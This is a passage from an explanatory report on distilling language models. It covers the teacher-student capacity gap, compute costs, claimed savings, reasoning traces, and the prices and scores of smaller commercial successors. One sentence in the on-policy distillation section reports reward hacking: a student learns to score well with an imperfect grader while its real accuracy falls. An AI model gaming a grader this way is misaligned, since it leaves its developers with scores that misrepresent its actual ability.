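| 2.30 | 0.18 | 2.48 |
| 2.20 | 0.29 | 2.49 |
| 2.00 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

When the teacher's loss falls from 2.60 to 2.40, the student's extra loss over the teacher grows by 0.08, so the student's loss falls by 0.12. When the teacher's loss falls from 2.30 to 2.00, the extra loss grows by 0.35, so the student's loss rises by 0.05. The student's loss is still lower than the 2.60 it would reach without a teacher.

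The fitted formula matched the Apple results to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it. That is accurate enough to show the trend but not to choose between two similar teachers, because 1% of a loss of 2.5 is 0.025, and losses near the bottom of the curve can differ by less than that. Every term in the formula is positive, so the student's predicted loss is always higher than the teacher's, but in some of the runs the student beat its teacher.

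### The capacity gap

The worsening at the bottom of the table is the capacity gap. Past some point, a better teacher stops helping a student of fixed size, and then makes it worse. In the Apple experiments, the divergence between teacher and student grew with the teacher's ability in every case. Eventually the student lost more by imitating its teacher poorly than it gained from having a better teacher.

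Busbridge and his co-authors offer a simplified mathematical model of how this can happen. The target is a sum of components, the student can represent only the first few, and a cap limits the overall size of each model's coefficients. Suppose the target has four components of strength 1, the student can represent two, and the cap is 1.41 (the square root of 2). A teacher that can also represent only two gets both exactly right, and its error is 1.41 because it misses the other two. A teacher that can represent all four has to shrink each to 0.71 to stay under the cap, but its error is only 0.59. A student that copies the first two components from the larger teacher has an error of 1.47, compared with 1.41 if it copies the smaller teacher.

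The proof holds only if the cap stays the same as the teacher grows. Larger language models usually get better at both easy and hard material, so the proof shows how a gap could arise, but not that language models work this way. The researchers also tested the idea on small networks that had to solve a puzzle. The same rise and fall appeared whether they enlarged the teacher or trained a teacher of fixed size on more data, but only if the puzzle mixed easy cases with hard ones.

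Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, looked for the gap with a different mixture of losses. They pretrained 24 teachers, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and paired each with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. The students learned from both the actual text and the teacher's probabilities, with six different weightings of the two. The table gives the student's average improvement on 15 benchmarks, as a percentage of its score without a teacher.

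| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 80 billion | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 300 billion | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The largest teacher helped most after 30 billion tokens of training, and the gain was smaller at every longer training length. After 300 billion tokens, a teacher the same size as the student was better than either larger one. Even a teacher identical to the student except for the random seed gave a 1.5% improvement.

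These differences are small. The student scored 40.1% on average without a teacher, so a 4.3% improvement is about 1.7 percentage points and a 2.8% improvement is about 1.1. Each figure is also the best of six weightings, and the benchmark scores were noisier than the other measures. On text like the training text, the improvement from the 8-billion-parameter teachers stayed between 3.9% and 4.3% at every training length from 50 billion tokens up.

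Lu and Liu also disagree with the Apple researchers about what makes a good teacher. On text like the training text, the teacher's loss alone predicted the student's gain, as the Apple researchers had found. On other kinds of text and on the benchmarks it did not, and smaller teachers with a higher loss sometimes produced better students. A developer who cares about benchmark scores may therefore choose the wrong teacher by using the Apple formula, although in the Apple experiments scores on standard English tasks followed the loss closely.

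### The gap in on-policy distillation

The pattern looks much the same in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5 teachers of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then paired every teacher with every size of student and recorded the best accuracy the student reached in each of the 25 pairings, on about 6,300 test problems.

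The two largest students improved steadily as the teacher grew. The 14-billion-parameter student rose from 77.7% with the smallest teacher to 87.3% with the largest, and the 7-billion one from 72.7% to 81.9%. The smallest student's score fell from 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher to 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one.

A student's own size mattered far more than its teacher's. No teacher raised the 0.5-billion-parameter student's score much above 40%, while the 3-billion-parameter teacher scored 73.6%. When teacher and student were the same size, distillation brought the student within half a percentage point of the score it would have reached through reinforcement learning directly. In these tests, no small student matched a much larger teacher of the same generation.

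Bao and his co-authors summarise the results in a formula for the student's remaining errors. With G for the student's best accuracy, G_T for the teacher's, and sizes in billions of parameters:

1 − G = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

When the teacher is larger than the student, the formula substitutes the student's own size and accuracy for the teacher's, because larger teachers added so little. Doubling the student's size while keeping the same smaller teacher removes about 19% of the student's errors. For a 7-billion-parameter student and the 3-billion-parameter teacher above, the formula gives an accuracy of 79.5%, and the student reached 80.3%.

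The positive exponent on N_T means that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller is better. The researchers tested this by giving a 7-billion-parameter student two teachers in turn. A fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6% raised the student's score to 77.5%. A 3-billion-parameter teacher, taken from a tenth of the way through its reinforcement learning, scored slightly higher at 66.0% but raised the student's score only to 73.8%. The formula had predicted 77.1% and 74.1%. However, the larger teacher was also less fully trained, so it may have taught less because it had learned less of the skill from reinforcement learning that the researchers wanted to transfer.

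They also recorded how likely the teacher rated the student's text during training. Wherever a student's accuracy fell late in training, these ratings kept rising. This is a familiar failure in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to score well with an imperfect grader. Developers therefore need a separate test to know when to stop training.

Each of these figures comes from a single run and is the best point on a curve measured on the test problems themselves. A drop of three points is probably too large to be sampling error on 6,300 problems, but repeated runs might change the smaller differences.

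### Ways to narrow the gap

One remedy, proposed by image recognition researchers in 2019, is to stop training the teacher early. Lu and Liu's result for their largest teacher is consistent with this, since it helped students most on benchmarks after 30 billion tokens of training. They also found that the best weight to give a large teacher's probabilities was lower when the teacher was overtrained than when it was less trained, so a developer can also keep a strong teacher and rely on it less.

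Another remedy, from 2020, is to distil in stages, from the large model to a middle-sized one and then to the small one. Bao and his co-authors tested stages in the opposite direction, using reinforcement learning on the smallest model only and then distilling from it through progressively larger students. Every chain did slightly worse than distilling directly from the smallest model. The largest student scored 76.8% through a chain and 77.7% directly. This result bears on whether developers can train one small expert cheaply and reuse it, but it doesn't settle whether stages help when distilling from a large model to a small one.

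A third option is to raise the temperature, which softens the teacher's probabilities and can make them easier for a small student to learn. Busbridge and his co-authors found that a temperature of 1, which means no softening, worked best. They suspect that earlier studies found otherwise because the students in those studies trained on the same data repeatedly.

The choice of teacher can also vary from one prompt to the next. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) uses a router to choose which of 15 to 19 teachers supplies the training answer for each prompt, based on the student. This approach treats the gap as depending on how well each piece of training data suits the student, as well as on overall size.

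### Distilling compared with training from scratch

A student trained with a teacher gets more from each token it reads, but the teacher costs computation too. Busbridge and his co-authors used this approximate sum, in which F(N) is the computation a model of size N needs to read one token:

total = 3 × F(N_S) × D_S + F(N_T) × D_S + 3 × F(N_T) × D_T

The first term is for training the student, the second for having the teacher read the student's text, and the third for training the teacher on D_T tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as reading, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the model's parameters. The researchers used their fitted formula to find the best use of a given compute budget, depending on which terms count toward the budget.

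| The developer pays for | Typical situation | Distillation compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| The student only | Teacher exists, and its probabilities are already stored | Better up to a certain budget |
| The student and the teacher's reading | Teacher exists | Better up to a certain budget |
| The student and the teacher's training | New teacher, with probabilities stored for many students | Worse, then about equal at very large budgets |
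| All three | New teacher for one student | Worse, then about equal at very large budgets |

Larger students need more training before the ordinary method catches up with distillation. A small model trained on a great deal of text is therefore the least likely to benefit from a teacher. Ordinary training eventually matches distillation from an ideal teacher and surpasses distillation from any other. Distillation speeds up learning, but a model's size limits what it can represent, however it is trained.

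An invented example shows how much computation the teacher can add. Suppose a student with 3 billion parameters trains on 250 billion tokens, using a teacher with 10 billion parameters that was trained on 200 billion tokens. A common approximation is that a model uses 2 floating-point operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
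| Teacher reads the student's text | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| Training the teacher | 12.0 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 21.5 × 10²¹ |

With the same total computation, the 3-billion-parameter model could have been trained without a teacher on about 1.2 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and uses them to train ten students of this size, the teacher adds 1.7 × 10²¹ operations per student, or 38% on top of the student's own training. A company that sells its large model to customers has already paid for the teacher, so the first two rows of the earlier table apply to it.

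The best teacher also depends on how much of its cost is charged to the student. If training the teacher is free and only running it costs money, the best teacher is relatively small and trained on an enormous amount of text. If the whole cost is charged to one student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student once the budget is large. Neither is much like the usual picture of a flagship model many times the student's size.

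Busbridge and co-authors argue that distillation should not beat ordinary training when the compute budget includes training the teacher, because otherwise an indirect method would do better than training directly for the goal. That is a reasonable expectation but not a proof. Their result comes from a fitted formula, extrapolated to budgets far beyond those of their runs.

Lu and Liu's results allow a rough estimate of how much a teacher helps. Their best student would score about 41.8% on the benchmarks after training on 50 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained without a teacher scored 41.9% after 80 billion. On this measure, the best teacher helped about as much as 60% more text. But that teacher was the same size as the student, had been trained on 300 billion tokens and scored 43.2%, so a developer who wanted one good model of that size would have done better to keep the teacher.

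### The claim of a 2,000-fold saving

In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Wani, Page and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo give a much larger figure. They conclude that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters takes over 2,000 times less computation than training its ordinary counterpart.

The comparison is between Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of it that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by an updated R1.

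| Step | Operations | Counted for the distilled model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen3-8B | 1.73 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the teacher, R1 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| R1 writes the training text | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the student on it | 0.3 × 10²⁰ | Yes |

Wani and his co-authors divide the first row by the sum of the last two. But DeepSeek started from the finished Qwen3-8B, so the distilled model also needed all of the pretraining. With pretraining included, the distilled model took about 0.05% more computation than the ordinary model. With the teacher's training also included, at the figure in the researchers' own results, it took about four times as much as the ordinary model.

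The "ordinary" model, Qwen3-8B, was itself distilled from the two largest Qwen3 models. The comparison is therefore between a distilled model and the same model after a second round of distillation from a different teacher. The second round raised its AIME 2024 score from 76% to 86% but barely changed its GPQA Diamond score, which went from 62% to 61.1%.

Some of the inputs are rough. The researchers assumed 750 tokens for each training sample, but DeepSeek reported an average of 5,355 for the dataset. They also counted all 685 billion of R1's parameters, although it uses only about 37 billion for each token. These errors roughly offset each other, and correcting both raises the ratio to about 3,300. The main problem is that the ratio leaves out the cost of producing a small model in the first place. It is a fair measure of the extra cost for somebody who already has a good open model and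 a strong teacher, the situation in which Wani and his co-authors recommend distillation.

### Which students gain from reasoning traces

DeepSeek's R1 students learned mainly from long reasoning traces. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models in general can make use of such traces. It used a single teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose reasoning the user can switch on or off. The teacher answered the same questions both ways, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers. The researchers fine-tuned base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on either the short answers or the reasoned ones, then tested them on 12 benchmarks.

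Reasoning traces helped most on mathematics and on questions that call for a written answer. On those tasks, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces came close to, and sometimes matched, a 14-billion-parameter student trained on short answers. On general multiple-choice questions the gains were small and inconsistent, and below 1.5 billion parameters, training on short answers worked as well. Further training on mathematics made the smallest student worse overall.

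A 3-billion-parameter model that matches a 14-billion-parameter one is not as good value as its size suggests, because it has to write out its reasoning every time. In a 2026 revision of the study, Boizard and his co-authors compared training on short answers with training on reasoning traces at equal computation. Short answers were the best choice, or close to it, in the vast majority of cases, so a developer with a fixed budget could usually do as well with a larger model that answers briefly. Reasoning traces were worth the extra computation only for models with at least 7 billion parameters, on tasks with written answers. When the smaller models failed, their answers were long, which made them more expensive to run.

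The revision also describes two compromises that use less compute. Training first on short answers and then on reasoning traces, with traces making up 25% to 50% of the examples, gave most of the gain in accuracy with much less training. Mixing the two kinds from the start, with traces in the minority, improved accuracy while keeping answers short. Once traces made up more than half the mixture, the students switched to reasoning on everything, and the compute saving disappeared.

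Other researchers have adapted the reasoning traces. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer struggle to learn from long chains of reasoning. The study's solution, Mix Distillation, alternates long and short chains in training.

Distillation also does not always beat reinforcement learning by the wide margin DeepSeek reported. Boizard and his co-authors cite results from the French company Mistral, which trained a 24-billion-parameter model both ways. The version distilled from a larger model's traces averaged 60.7% on Mistral's benchmarks, compared with 58.9% for the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

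### Limits of scale and measurement

The largest student in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4 Flash uses about as many for each token, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and stores more, and none of the experiments varied that design. The gap in training data is wider, since DeepSeek pretrained Flash on 32 trillion tokens, more than 60 times the most that Busbridge and his co-authors used. If their formula holds at that scale, a small commercial model may be trained on enough text that a teacher in pretraining would add little. This is an extrapolation, because none of the studies here ran a controlled test at that scale.

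The relative sizes of teacher and student are less of a worry. Meta's Behemoth has about 17 times as many active parameters as its student, Maverick, and the experiments include pairs with larger ratios.

Much of the evidence concerns loss in pretraining, and Song and Zheng caution that the scaling results apply to distillation on existing text, not on text the student writes itself. Busbridge and his co-authors say their web text is poorly suited to developing or testing reasoning. They also did not test students trained on a teacher's written answers, the method DeepSeek used to make the R1 students. The mathematics experiments use on-policy distillation, but on school-level and competition problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. These experiments cannot show whether a student also learns its teacher's skill at long programming tasks.

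The measured capacity gap between two models also depends on the distillation method. Bao and his co-authors scored each token by how much reinforcement learning had changed the probability the teacher gave it, instead of by the usual comparison of teacher and student. Student performance peaked higher with this method in 12 of 17 pairs, but mostly where the teacher was smaller than the student. Only two of the 17 pairs had a larger teacher, so the method's value for shrinking models is still largely unknown.

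All of these experiments hold the generation of technology fixed, which is their biggest difference from commercial releases. The teacher and student usually share an architecture and training data. A commercial successor comes out months after its parent, with better data, a revised design, longer reinforcement learning and perhaps a teacher as well. The experiments can roughly estimate how much of the improvement comes from the teacher, but not how much comes from the other changes.

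## Releases from 2023 to 2025 in which smaller models overtook larger ones

Buyers came to expect a cheaper model of equal ability after each flagship, more because of commercial releases than experiments. In July 2024, *Smaller, Cheaper, Faster, Sober* (Willison, 2024) relayed Drew Breunig's observation that the best models were converging on the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, and competing on speed and price rather than ability. Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models, declined to predict whether the next generation would be much more capable, because anyone who knew probably worked for a company with billions of dollars at stake.

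### Seven successors and their parents

The table covers seven of the best-known releases. Price ratios are the successor's price divided by the parent's, first for input tokens and then for output tokens. Score differences are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the successor did better. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of academic subjects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects for a model to fix by changing the code.

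| Parent → successor | Months apart | Price ratio | Score difference | Distillation disclosed at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 → GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 0.33, 0.50 | No scores published | No; OpenAI credited optimisation |
| GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-4o | 6 | 0.50, 0.50 | GPQA +0.6, MMLU +0.5 | No; OpenAI credited efficiency work |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4o mini | 2 | 0.03, 0.04 | GPQA −9.7, MMLU −5.2 | No |
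| Claude 3 Opus → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 0.20, 0.20 | GPQA +9.0, MMLU +1.5 | No; Anthropic kept its methods secret |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro → Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 0.04 to 0.08 | Ahead on "key benchmarks" | No |
| o1 → o3-mini (medium effort) | 2 | 0.07, 0.07 | GPQA −0.8, MMLU −5.9 | No; OpenAI credited a focus on science, maths and code |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0.20, 0.20 | SWE-bench Verified +2.7 | No |

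The GPQA and MMLU scores come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of tests with a table of results. For other companies' models, OpenAI lists scores reported elsewhere and does not know which prompts produced them.

OpenAI cut the price of its flagship model with GPT-4 Turbo and again with GPT-4o, but its announcements described neither model as smaller. GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, down from $30 and $60 for GPT-4. OpenAI called it more capable than GPT-4 but gave no benchmark scores, and its later results table leaves out the original GPT-4. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo is therefore good evidence that the price fell, but only weak evidence about ability.

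GPT-4o followed in May 2024 at half of Turbo's price and twice its speed. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that it matched Turbo on English text and code, and credits efficiency work "at every layer of the stack". The saving was larger than the price list shows, because GPT-4o's new tokeniser split the same text into fewer tokens. OpenAI's sample sentence shrank from 27 tokens to 24 in English and from 145 to 33 in Gujarati, so processing it cost about 44% as much as with Turbo in English and 11% as much in Gujarati.

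GPT-4o mini was far cheaper than GPT-4o but clearly weaker, so it fits the pattern only when compared with an older large model, most obviously the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Mini scored 70.2% against Turbo's 64.5% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but trailed on GPQA (40.2% against 41.4%) and was 3.4 points behind on MMLU. Its input price was a 67th of Turbo's and its output price a 50th. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) also advertised a win over GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. According to a footnote, that result was for an earlier version of mini, measured against the January Turbo.

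The strongest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released it in June 2024 at the price of its middle tier, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude 3 Opus, released three months earlier, cost $15 and $75 (Willison, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). Sonnet beat Opus on all seven tests in OpenAI's table and ran twice as fast. On Anthropic's test of fixing and extending open-source code, Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%. Neither model wrote out long reasoning before answering, so the fivefold difference in token price is a fair guide to the difference in cost. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fortune (2024) that details of the model's training were "heavily proprietary".

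Google's evidence is thinner. *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, from December 2024, reports that the small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks at twice the speed. LLM Stats' *Gemini 2.0 Flash vs Gemini 1.5 Pro Comparison* lists Flash at a 25th of 1.5 Pro's price, but it probably uses Google's 1.5 Pro rate for long prompts. The rate for short prompts was half that, which would make Flash's price about a twelfth of 1.5 Pro's. Flash was still behind the Pro model of its own generation, an experimental 2.0 Pro that Google (2025) released two months later and called its best model yet for coding and complex prompts.

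OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, overtook its parent, o1, only in some subjects. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at medium reasoning effort. At low effort it scored 67.6% on GPQA, eight points below o1. OpenAI kept selling o1 as its model for broader general knowledge, which is consistent with o1's lead on MMLU. According to Willison, o3-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1. OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning tokens on both models, but o3-mini would have needed more than 13 times as many tokens as o1 to cost as much.

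Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight weeks after Opus 4.1 and at a fifth of its price. Sonnet 4.5 solved about 14 more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but the test conditions may have differed, because Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking (written-out reasoning) and averaged Sonnet 4.5's score over ten trials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* also reports gains outside coding, with experts in finance, law, medicine and science rating its knowledge and reasoning well above those of Opus 4.1.

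### How much smaller the successors were

None of these three companies published parameter counts for the models in the table, so "smaller" is an inference in every row. The best-known attempt to estimate the sizes is *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), written when Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. OpenAI's largest models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and, by Erdil's figure, 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that trend had continued, the models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size, and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

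Some of the evidence comes from open models, whose sizes are public. By December 2024, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) outscored the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Artificial Analysis's index.

Erdil estimated the sizes of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Using Epoch's model of serving costs and assuming that an NVIDIA H200 chip costs $3 an hour, Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply such chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. After allowing for OpenAI's profit margin, Erdil found that a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o's speed and price. Taking GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, that is 225 billion. Erdil rounded this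 to 200 billion and warned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, giving a range of 100 to 400 billion.

The true uncertainty is probably wider. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, and the estimate for GPT-4o is a fraction of it. The profit margin is also a guess, and the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends heavily on it. Erdil noted that a very well optimised system might run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and break even at Sonnet's price. If Anthropic did not charge well above cost, Sonnet could have been as large as GPT-4.

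A mixture-of-experts model's speed and price depend mainly on its active parameters, so a fast, cheap one may still be very large in total. Prices can also change for reasons other than size. GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in June 2024, and $2.50 and $10 by February 2025, under the same name. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI attributes GPT‑4.1's lower price to more efficient serving.

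An analyst who infers that a model is small from its low price cannot then use that price as evidence that small models are better value. Cheaper closed models did catch up with expensive ones, but open models such as Llama 3.3 are better evidence that size contributed.

Erdil proposed several causes for the shrinkage, and most of them don't require a larger parent:

- **Demand.** After ChatGPT and GPT-4, the cost of serving users began to rival the cost of training. It then pays to train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal if training were the only expense. Meta did this between Llama 2 and Llama 3, when its 70-billion-parameter model stayed the same size and used much more training computation.
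- **Distillation.** Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably learned from larger models, but offered no direct evidence.
- **Revised scaling laws.** Research in 2020 had recommended many parameters for each training token. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla recommended far fewer, so developers who followed it built smaller models and trained them on more data.
- **Reasoning.** When a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, fast and cheap tokens are worth more.
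- **Synthetic data.** Developers can spend computation on generating better training text, which improves a model without enlarging it.

Two of these could happen only once. Developers will not switch to the Chinchilla recipe again, and Erdil expected demand to grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4. Better chips also favour larger models, because a small model may lose track of a long task however many tokens it uses. Erdil therefore gave about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. A 100-trillion-parameter model was already possible on 2024 hardware, but Erdil put its price at around $3,000 per million output tokens and doubted that most customers would pay it.

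Outsiders can't properly check that forecast because OpenAI and Anthropic still don't publish the sizes of their models. Open models, however, are growing again. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than Erdil's figure for GPT-4.

### Large models that left the market or never reached it

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released as a research preview on 27 February 2025 and called its largest model, looked like the return to size that Erdil expected. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists its prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of query. At launch, OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) that it might withdraw the model from its API, the service through which developers pay for models by the token.

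On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in three months. The table compares both models with o3-mini, which was released four weeks before GPT-4.5. MultiChallenge tests whether a model follows instructions across a conversation, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
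| Price, input and output | $75, $150 | $2, $8 | $1.10, $4.40 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.5 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.0 | 54.6 | 49.3 |
| MultiChallenge | 43.8 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| SimpleQA | 62.5 | 41.6 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 was almost certainly smaller than GPT-4.5, and it did better on programming and mathematics at between a 19th and a 38th of the token price. It replaced GPT-4.5 even though the older model kept a clear lead on factual recall and a smaller one on following instructions. OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4.1 was similar or better on "many key capabilities". In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum about GPT-4.5's withdrawal, one developer found GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o but well short of GPT-4.5, and guessed that size mattered.

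GPT-4.5 also departs from the usual pattern of a later, smaller model catching up, because o3-mini was already beating it on mathematics, science and code the day GPT-4.5 came out. The advantage came from training o3-mini to reason, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-4.5. OpenAI also described techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones, the reverse of ordinary distillation. It promised to carry GPT-4.5's writing quality and humour into later models but did not explain how, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 was used as a teacher for them.

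The shortage of hardware seems to have mattered as much as the scores. According to The Decoder, the presenters at the GPT-4.1 launch joked, "We need those GPUs back." A developer can therefore withdraw a model to put the chips to more profitable use, even while some buyers still prefer that model.

Meta's Behemoth fits the pattern poorly for the opposite reason. Meta disclosed that it had used Behemoth as the teacher for Llama 4 Maverick, but it postponed Behemoth's release and published neither the model nor a price during 2025. Buyers therefore could not choose between the two, and Maverick's value relative to its teacher is unknown.

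Anthropic also released a strong mid-sized model without its larger counterpart. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024. Erdil still listed that model as forthcoming in mid-December, and the next Opus that Anthropic released was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. For nearly a year, customers had no larger model of the same generation to compare with Sonnet, which made Sonnet look like better value than it might have otherwise.

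### Separating size from release date

In all seven pairs, the cheaper model was also the newer one, so general progress could explain the result even without distillation. Models of different sizes released together help separate the effect of size from the effect of release date. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the same day, and the announcement compares both with the previous generation.

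| | Price, input and output | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $2.50, $10 | 46.0 | 13.1 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15, $0.60 | 40.2 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00, $8 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.40, $1.60 | 65.0 | 49.6 | 23.6 |

On GPQA, GPT-4.1 mini scored 25 points higher than GPT-4o mini and only one point lower than GPT-4.1, so on that test a model's generation mattered far more than its size. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 mini scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o mini but 31 points lower than GPT-4.1. It also scored ten points lower than GPT-4o, so the claim that it had overtaken GPT-4o at about a sixth of the price is true for short questions but not for repairing software.

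Two details reduce the apparent gains on the short questions. OpenAI noted that GPT-4o's GPQA score rises from about 46% to 54% with a better method of picking out its final answer, which removes nearly half of GPT-4.1 mini's lead over it. GPT-4.1's training data also ran to June 2024, after the AIME 2024 contest and the publication of GPQA, whereas GPT-4o mini's stopped in October 2023, before either. Newer models may therefore have seen questions, or discussions of them, that older ones could not have. This could have raised their scores without making them more able, though it is unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

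Llama 3.1 is useful for comparison because Meta published the models' sizes. The versions with 405, 70 and 8 billion parameters scored 50.7%, 41.7% and 30.4% on GPQA, and each larger model scored higher than the next smaller one on all six tests for which OpenAI's table has scores.

Google's Gemini 1.5 models are the period's clearest example of a disclosed teacher and student that were both on sale. In May 2024 Google announced that it had trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distillation from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash was cheaper but weaker, scoring 77.9% on MMLU to Pro's 81.9% and 40.9% on MATH to Pro's 58.5%. The next generation of Flash was the first to outperform 1.5 Pro.

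To measure what a teacher contributes, a developer would have to train the same small model twice on the same data with the same recipe, once with the teacher and once without. A third version, trained with the data and methods of the parent's generation, would show how much came from general progress. Suppose the small model scores 40% with last year's data and methods, 58% with this year's, and 64% with this year's plus a teacher. Progress then accounts for 18 points and the teacher for six. The developer would also need to repeat each run, because small differences can arise by chance, and use test questions written after all the training data was collected.

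None of the companies in the table of seven pairs has published such a comparison, and the closest available evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 26 points higher on AIME 2024 and 7 points higher on GPQA when trained on R1's reasoning traces than when trained with reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that the teacher matters a lot for some kinds of reasoning. In Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments, no teacher improved results by as much as two points. DeepSeek-V4 Flash beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro before DeepSeek had distilled anything into it.

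## Price records across many models

The result of comparing two releases depends on which two you choose. To avoid this problem, several research groups have collected prices and test scores for dozens or hundreds of models and tracked the lowest price for a given score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the measure for a single model as the least money it needs to reach a target score. A model that never reaches the target has no finite figure. The market record on any date is the lowest figure among the models on sale.

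These records are only indirect evidence on whether smaller successors have been better value, because a new record can come from any developer and a model of any size, and that model may not have been distilled from the one it replaces.

### Price per token at equal scores

In 2025, Epoch AI published a much-cited set of price records based on six tests, including GPQA, MMLU, mathematics problems and a short programming test called HumanEval. Each time a model set a new high score on a test, that score became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch AI went through the models in order of release and kept each one that met it at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, and the slope gives the yearly rate of price change.

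The table shows the price record for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. Prices are per million tokens, weighted three parts input to one part output.

| Model | Release | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39 |
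| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while actual prices fell about 313-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. Most of the drop came in the six months to May 2024, and the price then barely changed for seven months. Only one of the five cheaper models, GPT-4 Turbo, came from GPT-4's developer.

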